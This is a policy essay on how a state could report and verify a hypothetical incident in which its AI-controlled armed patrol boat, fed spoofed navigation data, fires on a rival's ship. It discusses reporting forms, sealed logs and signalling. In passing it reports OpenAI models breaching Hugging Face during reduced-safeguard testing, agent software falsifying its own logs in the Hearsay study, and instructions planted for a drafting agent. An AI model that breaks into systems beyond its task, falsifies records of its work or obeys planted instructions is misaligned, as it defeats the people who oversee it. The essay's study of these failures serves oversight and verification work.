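Karson and Koh suggest basing a shared US-China template on existing civilian work, including a framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists the framework's 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system is related to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date and country are optional, which may suit a database of past events, but a warning would be useless without them. The framework allows others to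 make more fields mandatory.

It also distinguishes an incident, which has caused harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. A has to report both, and the hazard (the second boat) is more urgent.

The form below adapts these fields. The names, distances and times after 03:19 are made up.

| Field | Nearest OECD criterion | A's message at 03:26 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | None | 001, first report |
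| Time | Date of first known occurrence (optional) | Our boat fired at 03:12. We noticed at 03:19. |
| Place | Country (optional) | Six miles south of North Point light, by shore radar. Ignore the position the boat broadcasts. |
| System type | Tasks; autonomy level (both optional) | Armed uncrewed patrol boat under AI control. It had standing permission to fire without human approval. |
| Current status | Action taken: ceasing (optional) | First boat: radar shows it stopped; weapons still loaded. Second boat: we ordered it at 03:22 to hold fire and turn north. It has acknowledged but not yet turned. |
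| Remaining danger | Severity: hazard (mandatory) | Second boat is 14 miles north-west of your ship and could have it in range at 03:50. No other boat running this agent can reach you within two hours. |
| Steps taken | Action taken: prevention, mitigation (optional) | We have ordered every boat running this agent to hold fire. Our rescue craft will approach only if you ask. |
| Confidence | None | Nobody in our command ordered the attack: high, from command records. Position data was wrong: high, from shore radar. Outside manipulation: suspected, source unknown. Second boat will turn: not yet confirmed. |
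| Next update | None | 03:32, whether or not we know more. |
| Contact | Submitter information (mandatory) | Cdr Hale, duty commander, fleet operations room. Deputy: Lt Orr. Either can take any message. |

The officer could read this aloud in about a minute and a half. The form names a deputy because 27 minutes were lost at Deir ez-Zor when the Russian callers would speak only to their usual contact. It also gives a time for the next update so that B does not have to guess what silence means.

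A could add one more line if its government had approved it beforehand: "If the second boat is still closing at 03:40, we will not treat your disabling it as an attack." That would give B's commander a way to protect the ship without starting a wider fight. But A would be giving up a boat, and few navies would let a watch officer make that offer on their own authority.

### What a navy would refuse to fill in

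Other fields in the OECD framework would alarm any navy: the AI system's name and version, its developer, how widely it is deployed, whether its training data contributed to the incident, and the steps to reproduce the incident. For A, those steps would amount to instructions for deceiving its fleet, sent to a government that may already have done so. The framework also requires supporting material, which would probably be secret logs that nobody could review for release in seven minutes.

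Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, explain why these fields are so different from the ones in A's message. Safety work protects people from an AI system, and sharing information about hazards is critical to learning from them. Sharing carries risks in security work, which protects the system from outsiders, because it can expose the system's weaknesses. The patrol boat case involves both. B needs to know what the boats might do next, but not how somebody got false data into them.

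A navy would also be reluctant to reveal where its other boats are, though B's radar can probably see the nearby ones already. But B can't tell which of them run the same agent, and a weakness in one boat that runs it may well exist in all the others that do. Boats with other software may not be safe either, because flaws often transfer between different AI systems, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

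A could reveal less by identifying only the boats that could reach B's ships within two hours. It should take the boats' positions from its own radar, since the positions they report may be false.

### The first hour

At 03:30, shore radar shows the second boat turning north, and A tells B without waiting for the scheduled update. If the boat had kept going, A would have had to report that just as quickly, because B's commander would have had only 20 minutes to move away or prepare to fire.

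A can then compare the boat's data with its own. The boat recorded a fast attack craft, while shore radar showed only a coastguard ship. A broken receiver could explain a false position, but chance is less likely to produce both a false position and a false radar track that together make a coastguard ship look like an attacker. A single software fault could still have corrupted both, so by 04:19 A can truthfully call manipulation likely but not certain.

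The second message should be in writing and should also ask questions. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as usually one-way, from a company to an authority, but here only B knows how many people are dead or injured and whether the ship can move. A should not guess at casualties or describe the damage as light.

A should not tell B that the rest of its fleet is safe, either, because a boat with a correct position at 04:00 could receive a false one at 04:30. A can instead say that all boats running this agent have their weapons off and will keep them off until A tells B otherwise.

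### The first day

Civilian deadlines are much longer. New York's law on advanced AI gives companies about 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the SAFE draft would allow 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure and four business days to send the exchange a first confidential report. By then, B's government would have answered questions in parliament and possibly moved its fleet.

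By the evening, A's engineers or its contractor should have gone through the main logs, and may know when the false data began and which boats received it. If merchant ships nearby also had wrong positions, somebody was probably broadcasting false satellite signals, and a break-in to the boat's own systems is less likely. A can tell B the time, area and kind of false data, so that B can warn its ships and check their records for the same thing.

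A could not yet truthfully say who did it, or that its own software and staff had no part in it. If the signals seem to have come from B's coast, A can ask B to look into them without implying that B is responsible. In 2021, UN experts recommended the same approach for cyber attacks.

A should also tell B that it is preserving the evidence, even if A won't hand it over. The list in the SAFE draft is a good start: prompts, records of what the agent did, its calls to other software, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. For a patrol boat, A would need to add the raw satellite and radar data. A should also show B any public statement before releasing it, so that B's leaders don't first learn something from the news.

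### The following weeks

The SAFE draft would have companies publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days. A and B could use similar deadlines. Finland needed more than five months to explain four stray drones, so A should be ready to report at 30 days that it still doesn't know who was responsible.

By this stage, A probably knows how the false data reached the boat. It can describe the method in outline, say what it has changed, and tell B before any armed boats return to the disputed waters. It should not promise that the boats are now immune to manipulation, because a fix that stops this attack may fail against the next one.

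B will want to learn what went wrong, and it will want somebody to pay for the damage. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a penalty are less willing to report. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) proposes putting learning ahead of blame. A and B cannot leave out accountability when people may have died, but they can handle it separately from the technical review. Technical officials could hold the kind of review that Godek and Elmgren propose, while diplomats negotiate compensation and deal with any accusation against B or C.

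### When the first account is wrong

Even careful first accounts need correcting. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards. OpenAI called its first findings preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

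In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach approves of how Hugging Face's first notice handled uncertainty by saying that the company was still assessing the effects on customers and partners. Hugging Face later published a fuller account, but had to correct the stated length of the intrusion and the description of the datasets. On 30 July it also corrected what it had said about third parties, and the maintainers of a project called ExploitGym turned out to have had no part in OpenAI's deployment.

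Those corrections could be made with a few edits to a web page, but State A would find it harder to retract an accusation against State C.

The harm an error does depends on which statement is wrong. If A says it suspects manipulation and later finds a software fault, it has withdrawn only a suspicion. If A says the second boat has turned when it hasn't, B's commander may hold fire and lose the ship. The most damaging error over the longer term would be about the order to fire. If A's investigators found that a squadron commander had secretly told the boats that evening to treat coastguard ships as attackers, B would doubt everything else A had said, including the parts that were true.

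A can limit the damage by marking its corrections. The Marine Corps format gives every follow-up the number of the original report plus a letter, and labels it as amplifying an earlier message or deviating from one. If A copied this, message 001C might read, "Deviates from 001. Second boat turned at 03:30 but has turned back south." B's duty officer would know from the first word that someone had to call the ship.

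## What evidence could a rival check without seeing military secrets?

After A's first messages, B's government will ask for proof. The fullest proof is in secret records that A's navy would refuse to hand over, so A needs evidence that B can check without reading those records.

Ideally this evidence would be quick to produce and hard to fake. The table lists A's main options, fastest first, with rough guesses for the times.

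| Evidence | Earliest time | How hard to fake |
|---|---|---|
| The second boat turns away | Minutes | Very hard, but A can reverse the turn |
| The boats' targeting radars go silent | Minutes | Very hard, but A can switch them back on in seconds |
| B's own receivers recorded the false signal | Hours | Hard, since A would have had to broadcast it |
| A's armed boats stay in harbour | A day | Hard, unless A hides some boats |
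| Log entries that match a code A sent earlier | Hours to days | Easy if A wrote false entries before sending the code |
| A chip's signed statement of which software ran | Days | Hard, but A has had the chip in its hands |
| A neutral inspector's findings | Weeks or months | Depends on who built the equipment |

### What B can see for itself

B's commander can see on radar that the second boat turned north at 03:30, which helps the commander judge whether more fire is coming. The turn doesn't explain the first shot, because a government that had ordered a single shot could also turn its boats round afterwards.

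The value of such a step depends on how long A would need to undo it. A can turn a radar back on in seconds, but a boat that has sailed north for an hour needs about an hour to come back. B can't see whether A has switched off a boat's weapons, so moving the boat away reassures B more.

Over the following days, A can show restraint on a larger scale. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how a state could do this without a treaty. In one example, a state promises to limit its missiles and regularly shows that some of its silos are empty. A public random number generator helps select the silos, so the state cannot pick ones it has prepared, and satellites check that they are empty. A could keep its armed boats in port and use a public random number to choose which harbour to open to commercial satellites each day.

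None of this supports A's claim of manipulation. The best support would come from B's own records, which B can check without A's help. Receivers on the coastguard ship may have picked up the same false navigation signals. Independent checks of this kind bore out Johnson's denial in 1967 and Ukraine's explanation to Finland.

If B found the signal, it would know that a transmitter had been active, but not who had operated it. A could still be telling the truth if B found nothing, because a break-in to the boat's own systems would leave no trace on B's receivers.

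Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that states check arms agreements with physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently. They know of no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm. A's case is somewhat easier to check because false radio signals are physical. If a hidden instruction in a shipping database had misled the agent instead, almost all the evidence would be inside A's own computers.

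### How to seal a log

The boat's log should show what the agent received and did. But A owns the log and could edit it before showing it to anyone, so A needs a way to make edits visible.

The basic tool is a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte code. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its code, or to find a second file with the same code.

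In a hash chain, each log entry contains a short code computed from the entry before it. If somebody edits entry 500, its code no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces this idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on dating documents. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a version for AI agents that added only about 48 microseconds to each recorded action. They tampered with a 10,000-entry log in ten places, and the chain alone caught nine of the edits. It missed the edit to the last entry because no later entry stored that entry's code.

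A chain does not help much if the suspect, A, owns it, because A could change entry 500 and recalculate every later code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents a design for controlling AI agents, explains that a complete rewrite by someone with full access can be detected only by comparing the chain with a code stored elsewhere.

A can solve this by sending B a *cryptographic commitment*, a short code that fixes the content of a secret record A can reveal later. B cannot read the record from the code, and A cannot later produce a different record that fits it.

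A short entry such as "target: fast attack craft" has few plausible alternatives, so B could guess it by calculating the code for each one until it found a match. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between AI agents, prevents this by mixing a new 32-byte random number, called a salt, into each code.

B can make commitments too. A and B could each compute a code from their recordings of that night's navigation signals and exchange the codes before either reveals its recordings. When they reveal the recordings, each can be sure the other did not adjust its data to fit what it was shown.

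### A million entries and one code

Suppose the boat's log for the night has one million entries. At 512 bytes per entry, the size Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, the log would fill about half a gigabyte. A could hash the whole log as a single file, but then A would have to reveal all of it to prove anything about one entry.

A Merkle tree avoids this. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) defines one for public logs of the certificates that identify websites, and the same method works for a patrol boat's logs.

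A first calculates a code from each entry and its salt. It then joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 500,000 codes. It repeats this to get 250,000, then 125,000, and so on. After 20 rounds one code remains, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. A sends B this last code, called the root, which is 32 bytes long.

Weeks later, A wants to show B only the entry in which the agent classified the coastguard ship. It sends the entry, its salt and one further code for each round:

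20 codes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

B hashes the entry with its salt and joins the result to the first of the 20 codes. It hashes that pair, joins the result to the second code, and continues until it has used all 20. If the final result equals the root that A sent on the night, the entry was in the log at that time. B learns nothing about the content of the other 999,999 entries. (Entries near the end of the log may need slightly fewer codes.)

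Proofs can stay small even for much longer logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

A could also reveal its log entries in stages. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) designed a system in which a state commits at the start to a full secret list of its military sites, then reveals it piece by piece as inspections and negotiations proceed. They apply the idea to the possible denuclearisation of North Korea. A could similarly commit to the whole log on the first night, reveal the false position within a week, and release the sensor data after repairing its boats. B would know that A had not written the entries revealed later to suit the talks.

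Even one log entry can reveal something useful to an enemy, such as the distance at which the boat's sensors can classify a ship. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. With such a proof, A could show that a position in the sealed log was at least five miles wrong without disclosing the entry.

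### Proving when, who and which software

The root can only reveal changes made to the log after A sends the root. If A sends it with its second message at 04:19, A will have had 67 minutes since the shot to rewrite the log.

B can provide the timestamp by noting when the code arrives. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for checking AI data centres. The rival receives only hashes of the traffic, and both sides can record when each hash arrives. A passive splitter in the optical cable lets the owner check that nothing else is leaving, so the two sides do not have to trust the same chip.

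A would do better to send codes routinely, before anything goes wrong. If B received a new root every minute, A would have hardly any time to invent a story before the 03:13 root arrived. To avoid revealing how many boats are at sea, a navy could collect the codes from all its boats, combine them on shore, and send B one root a minute, even when every boat is in harbour.

If B may refuse to accept the codes, or A may need to convince other governments, a timestamp service can sign each code together with the time, or A can publish the code on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements and find that only the blockchain works without a prior agreement on whom to trust. They estimate that sealing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator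 can show different versions of the log to different people, so B and any other government that receives A's codes should compare them.

A **digital signature** shows who sent a code or wrote an entry. The boat's recorder signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This stops State C from sending B forged codes in A's name. It does not prove that an entry is true, because A could have its own recorder sign a false one.

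**Attestation** is a signed statement by hardware about which software was running on it. A security chip in the boat's computer hashes the software and its settings and signs the result, and B compares this with a hash that A registered earlier for its whole fleet. B can then tell, without seeing any code, whether the boat was running a special version. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which attestation covers each service's software image and permitted configuration. But if a squadron commander sent the boat new instructions as ordinary data after it had started, the hash would stay the same.

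B also has to trust the chip, even though A has had it in its own workshops. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe security features built into AI chips as one of six possible ways to check an agreement. They list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems and expect that states could get around the hardware-based methods until much more research is done.

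### What a perfect seal leaves open

If all these checks succeed, B knows that A did not change the record after sending the code, but not whether the record was complete or true when A sealed it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the software that runs a coding agent a hash chain for its log, then made it falsify the log as it worked. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the AI model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

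Dai and colleagues detected altered records by comparing them with a second record that a separate process kept outside the agent's software. This exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Careful reading alone was much less effective. In a separate test, the best AI reader noticed about half of the alterations, and a panel of people noticed 37%.

A's navy has second records too, such as its shore radar data and its list of orders. These would help A's own investigators, but B has less reason to trust them because A keeps them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about companies, whose internal audit logs still leave outsiders relying on the operator. A second record would be more useful to B if somebody else kept it, such as a merchant ship or the satellite company that carries messages to the boat.

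Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, shows that records alone cannot confirm that a forbidden action did not happen if it could have happened without changing them. A better seal therefore cannot solve this problem. Refuting a claim is easier, because one authentic record of a violation may be enough.

A's statement that nobody ordered the attack is a claim of this kind. Zhao recommends specifying the rule, the period, the records that would settle the claim and who writes those records. A could therefore say, "No order to fire and no change to the targeting rules reached the boat after it left harbour, according to the boat's log, our command network and the satellite company." Any such order or change in those records would refute the statement. Finding none would support it only if every message to the boat had to pass through a system outside A's control.

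The log also cannot show where the false data came from. It records that the receiver reported a certain position, but an enemy's transmitter, a faulty receiver or a transmitter that A itself had switched on could all have produced the same entry. Dai and colleagues built a comparable case by changing a failed software test into a pass before the result reached either the AI model or its log. The log accurately recorded the false input, and only a separate record of the test program exposed the change. A government that wanted an excuse to attack could feed its own boat false data, seal the log immediately and pass every check on the log.

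### How far should B change its mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change B's view:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is truthful ÷ chance of the evidence if A is lying)

Suppose B's analysts initially think there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that somebody manipulated the boat and an 80% chance that A ordered the attack and is lying. This example ignores malfunctions, and all its numbers are invented.

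A reveals the log entry with the false position, and the entry matches the root that A sent at 04:19. If A is truthful, it has perhaps a 90% chance of being able to do this. A lying A would have the same chance, because it had 67 minutes to write a false log. Dividing 0.9 by 0.9 gives 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4. The cryptography worked, but B has no more reason than before to believe the manipulation happened.

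Then B checks the coastguard ship's navigation records and finds the false signal. B's analysts estimate that there was a 50% chance of finding it if A is truthful, since the false data might have come by another route, and a 10% chance if A is lying, since few liars would have bothered to broadcast one. The finding is five times as likely if A is truthful, so the odds that A is truthful rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of about 56%.

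If B had found nothing, that would also have been evidence. The chances of finding nothing are 50% and 90%, so the odds would have fallen to 5 to 36, a probability of about 12%. A should consider this before urging B to search.

The log would be stronger evidence if its root had reached B at 03:13, because a liar would then have had to prepare the false entries before the shot. If B thinks there is only a 30% chance that a lying A would have planned so carefully, the log is about three times as likely if A is truthful. Multiplying by both three and five would overstate the odds that A is truthful, at 15 to 4, or 79%, because a liar careful enough to broadcast a false signal would probably have prepared the log as well.

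Odds of 5 to 4 would not satisfy B's parliament, but they might persuade a commander to hold fire. An official who started with odds of 1 to 50 would reach only 1 to 10 after the same discovery.

### A neutral inspector

B could learn more if a neutral party examined A's full records and kept their contents secret. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes something similar for a treaty on autonomous weapons, where the problem is to show after an attack that a person had ordered it. The state keeps the video, data and commands from each attack. A "glass box", named for its open design, stores a timestamped hash of these records, and an international organisation collects the hashes.

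The organisation could request the original data months later, when they no longer matter for the fighting. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes even before there is a treaty, as a confidence-building measure. A and B could adopt this with few changes, but A would have to make sure that the records survive, because the log may be lost if B sinks the boat. Altmann proposes that weapons that destroy themselves when they attack send their data to the control station beforehand, and A's boats could do the same.

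An inspector would also have to decide which entries to request. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of entries are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however many entries there are. Random sampling suits routine checks, but a sample of that size would have only about a 0.3% chance of including a single false entry among a million. After a strike, the inspector should therefore request the entries from the minutes before the shot.

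### A machine that answers only yes or no

Nuclear inspectors similarly need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. Their solution is an **information barrier**, a device that measures the object, compares the result with an agreed standard and reveals only whether the object passed.

Britain and Norway jointly designed a device to check whether a sealed container held the declared bomb material, and tested two prototypes in Norway in June 2009. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the bomb material, and Norway played the nuclear-armed state. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) reports that a green light meant the container held the declared material, and a red light meant the material was missing or there was too little of it. The device then immediately deleted its data. The two governments considered joint design essential because the light was all anyone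 would see.

For the patrol boat, the barrier could be a sealed computer that runs A's agent. The inspector would give the agent the boat's recorded inputs and ask whether it fires, then replace the false position and radar track with the correct ones and ask again. A yes followed by a no would show that the agent fired because of the false data. B would not see the software or the inputs, so it would need the codes from that night, and attestation, to be confident that the test used the right ones.

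AI agents do not always respond the same way to the same input, so the computer would have to run each case many times. A and B would have to agree beforehand on how many of those runs the agent must fire in for the result to count as a yes.

Enough yes-or-no answers can still reveal secrets, since 20 answers can single out one possibility among a million. An inspector who could keep asking how large a position error makes the agent fire would learn how to deceive A's fleet. A would therefore want to agree on the questions in advance and limit their number.

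Building a machine that both sides trust may be the hardest part. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) says a method for inspecting warheads must accept real ones, reject fakes and reveal no secrets, and that fear of leaks has kept such inspections out of practical use for more than fifty years. A hidden function in the electronics could pass secrets to the inspector or make a fake warhead pass as real for the owner. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) calls it "exceedingly difficult" to certify that the electronics contain no such function.

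For this reason, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) uses simpler analogue circuits instead of digital chips, but a patrol agent cannot run on those circuits. The paper also notes that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another, so A and B could hardly expect to build a trusted machine in the weeks after a strike.

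Rival states might not agree to an inspection at all. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre, studied 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons those treaties regulate have no oversight.

Interviews would need much less preparation. Baker and colleagues say that interviewing staff is relatively simple and has ample precedent, but they are unsure how well interviews work against people who lie. A neutral investigator could question the watch officer, the boat's engineers and the contractor separately and compare their accounts. The exercise in Norway offers a model for letting outsiders into a secret site. The hosts covered sensitive objects, collected the inspectors' phones, issued numbered notepads and read every note before it left the building. A and B would still have to find an investigator they both trust and rule out anyone from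 State C.

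## Why might a state stay silent, lie or be disbelieved?

B can check a message only if A sends one. At 03:19 somebody senior in A may argue for staying silent or for giving an account more flattering than the truth. Even if A tells the truth, B has good reasons to doubt it.

### What A gives away by calling

Calling B reveals that outsiders can fool A's boats, and anyone who learns how can do it again until A repairs them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) adds that disclosure might help a rival make its own AI systems more reliable, and therefore more effective. B may run similar boats and would like to know which sensors to distrust.

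A can avoid most of this by leaving the method out of its message, as the sample form does. A can't hide that something went wrong, but B already knows that from the damage to its ship.

This reply works only if B saw the attack. If the boat had fired into fog and missed, or an officer had spotted the false track and stopped the shot, B would not know about it and A would gain little by reporting it. Moscow was in that position after its false missile alarm in 1983 and is not known to have told Washington. Reports of near misses would be useful warnings, because the same false data could mislead B's ships next, but near misses are the incidents governments find easiest to hide.

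Admitting a loss of control is embarrassing in itself, especially for a navy that has promised its parliament that humans are in charge. According to Karson and Koh, President Xi has singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern, and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. An official whose leader has warned against losing control may be afraid to report that it has happened, but a government that plans for such events at least has an office that expects such reports.

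A's lawyers will worry about liability. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns a "responsibility gap", the fear that nobody would answer for what the machine did. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, looks instead at the responsibility of the state, which matters more here. A state generally answers for what its armed forces do, and B could probably establish whose boat it was without A's help, so A loses little by admitting the boat was its own. A can also pay compensation without accepting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed on the airliner that the Vincennes had shot down.

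### When the listener may be the culprit

B may have planted the false data itself, perhaps to get a pretext for seizing the disputed waters. If so, B would learn from A's call how A noticed the error and how quickly. In the sample message at 03:26, A says it found the error by shore radar, so B would know to deceive the shore radar as well next time. A also says its boats are holding fire, which would be useful to B if its navy wanted to move in that night.

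A could write "from a separate source" instead of "from shore radar", though this would make the claim harder for an innocent B to judge. A could also send crewed ships to the area before announcing that its armed boats have stood down.

State A may suspect that state B, the target of the strike, manipulated A's agent to create a pretext. B's reply to a message from A won't settle this, because guilty officials would act shocked too. But if B did want a pretext, A's silence would strengthen it. An early message, copied to other governments, would make it harder for B to present the strike as an unexplained attack. A's suspicion is therefore a good reason to keep the message short, but not to withhold it.

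### Why B would discount the claim

Political scientists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it takes almost no effort or risk and would be just as easy if it were false. The claim "Somebody tricked our boat" is an example. A *costly signal* is an act whose burden or risk an honest sender would accept but a dishonest one would not.

Suppose that avoiding retaliation is worth 100 to A, whether it is honest or not. The costs below are made up.

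| | A is honest | A ordered the strike and plans more | A ordered one strike only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit if B believes A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of sending the message | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of keeping armed boats in port for a month | 20 | 120 | 20 |

All three versions of A would send the message, so B learns nothing from it. An honest A would lose little by keeping the boats in port, because it wants to repair them anyway. An A that plans more attacks would lose its operation, a loss of 120 against a gain of 100. An A that wanted only one strike would readily accept its loss of 20. If B sees the boats stay in port, it can rule out an A that plans more attacks (the middle column), which is what B's commander most needs to know, but it still can't tell the other two apart. In terms of the Bayesian example, keeping the boats in port shifts B's odds, and the message doesn't.

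Leaders can also back up a signal by making it in public, where voters may punish them for going back on their word. Trager and Vavreck's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* found that American presidents can increase this political penalty through rhetoric alone. In some circumstances it becomes so severe that a president would rather fight a war he will not win than back down from a threat. If B's president publicly promises to punish A, proof of manipulation that arrives even a few hours later may be too late to use.

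A claim that the other state can't check can still be informative when both sides want the same outcome. If A and B both want to keep the second boat away from the coastguard ship, A has no reason to lie about where the boat is. A's claim that its agent was manipulated is harder to trust, because A would want B to believe it whether or not it was true.

According to *Can you have it both ways?* (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller, 2024), scholars often assume that a state can leave an attack unclaimed and still have its target understand who did it, while the lack of firm proof may protect the state from retaliation. Claiming manipulation might serve a guilty state even better than leaving the attack unclaimed, because the state could admit that the boat was its own, which B can prove, and deny only that it intended the attack.

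A state with a good explanation may still be disbelieved if relations are already bad. In February 1898 the American battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour, which Spain controlled. Many American naval officers first thought it was an accident, caused by a fire in a coal bunker next to the ammunition. But the rebellion in Cuba had already strained relations, and influential pro-war newspapers blamed Spain. A naval court then found that something outside the ship had caused the explosion, and by the end of April the two countries were at war. A cannot expect even the early support that Spain had from some of the victim's own experts.

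### What experiments have tested

In *Denying the Obvious*, Bloch and McManus (2024) tested whether an implausible denial calms the attacked country's public. Americans read a fictional report that foreign ships had sunk two American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. In the report, observers had identified the attacker, which either claimed or denied responsibility.

| Attacker and evidence | People | Effect of the denial on support for escalation |
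|---|---|---|
| Iran, identified by independent observers | 954 | Nearly 14 points lower on a 100-point scale |
| Qatar, same evidence | 477 | About one and a half times as large a drop |
| Iran, with satellite images and intelligence that its leaders ordered the attack | 492 | Less than a quarter of the first drop, and not statistically significant by the usual standard |

In the first experiment, support for air strikes fell by 22% and support for war by 19%. Pischedda and Cheon had earlier found no significant effect in a similar experiment about an explosion at a NATO base, so the result is not settled.

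A can't copy these denials, because B knows whose boat fired. Bloch and McManus attribute the largest share of the effect, 32% with Iran and 60% with Qatar, to doubt about who the attacker was. In the first two experiments, people who read a denial also felt less insulted and worried less about their country's reputation. A's claim might have those two effects too, since both depend on whether an attack looks like a deliberate challenge. Bloch and McManus expect partial denials to work less well than complete ones, but they did not test partial denials.

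These results also give B's officials a reason to doubt a denial. If an obviously false denial can lower the pressure to retaliate, a guilty government has good reason to issue one.

A war game described in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the patrol boat case. In it, 214 national security experts played American officials in 48 teams. During a standoff near Taiwan, an AI defence system on an American destroyer opened fire on Chinese militia boats, killing some of the people aboard. The organisers told the teams that the system had not performed as intended. The teams' next moves depended significantly on whether China seemed to want to escalate or to keep things as they were.

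Teams whose earlier choices had been peaceful still had a 65% chance of choosing an aggressive response after the misfire, compared with 94% for teams that had already been aggressive. "Aggressive" was a broad category that included defending and gathering intelligence, and the list of possible responses included diplomacy but had no separate item for explaining the misfire or offering compensation. Even so, A's government might send a reassuring message and then move its forces in a way that contradicts it.

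The players in this game were on the side that had caused the harm, so nobody had to persuade them that it was an accident. Research on civilian deaths has the same limitation. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?* describes six survey experiments by Roblin, in which support for using force fell as the deaths went from accidental to foreseeable. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on whether the machine's level of autonomy changes how much Americans blame drone operators for a deadly mistake. Both projects asked people about their own country's armed forces.

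Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing how people in the attacked state react when a rival says that its AI malfunctioned or that someone manipulated it. Researchers could run one cheaply by reusing the tanker story and having the attacker blame an order, a fault or a manipulated agent, with and without an offer to pay compensation. Officials would be harder to recruit than the public, but their answers would be better evidence of how a state would react at 03:26.

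### Faked voices, forged messages and floods

If State C tricked the boat, it will want A's explanation to fail, and it may attack the channel. It could clone the voice of A's duty commander from a recording, call B and say that the strike was a warning. During the Deir ez-Zor strike, the Russian callers waited for an officer they knew, but a familiar voice is much weaker proof of identity now that software can imitate it.

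B's officer can hang up and call back on a number from B's own list, or treat a spoken message as provisional until the matching text arrives. Either takes about a minute.

The two offices can protect the text with an authentication code. The sender's machine calculates a short code from the message and a secret key the offices shared in advance, and the receiver's machine repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed a word, the codes won't match, and C can't produce a valid code without the key. Each message also needs to contain a number and a time, or C could record a genuine "second boat has turned north" and send it again on another night.

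Governments should exchange the keys by hand. Washington and Moscow did something similar for the 1963 hotline, passing the coding tapes through their embassies. Both offices hold the same key, so either could have calculated the code, and a third government couldn't tell from it which one did. A digital signature is better for a message that A may want to show to others.

A valid code shows only that the message came from a machine with A's key. Someone inside A's office could still have written a false message. If the office uses an AI agent to draft or translate notices, an outsider could also plant instructions for that agent, much as somebody fed false data to the boat. A person should read every message before it is sent, and another should read it when it arrives.

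Authentication does not stop C from flooding the offices with notices. C could set off 30 false alarms across A's fleet in one night, and A would honestly report each one. The notice about the second boat might then wait in a queue. The offices need a priority mark for cases where people are in immediate danger, and a limit on how often anyone can use it.

C might also cut the link. A would then seem to be silent, and B would seem to be refusing to answer. The American and Russian nuclear centres test their line every two hours, so a break could go unnoticed for nearly that long, while A has 31 minutes. If A were already sending B a log code every minute, both offices would notice a break almost at once. They would know not to treat the silence as deliberate and could switch to another route.

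### When the fighting is faster than the call

A's watch officer took seven minutes to notice the strike. If the coastguard ship had carried an armed agent that returned fire automatically, the fight could have ended before anyone in either capital knew about it.

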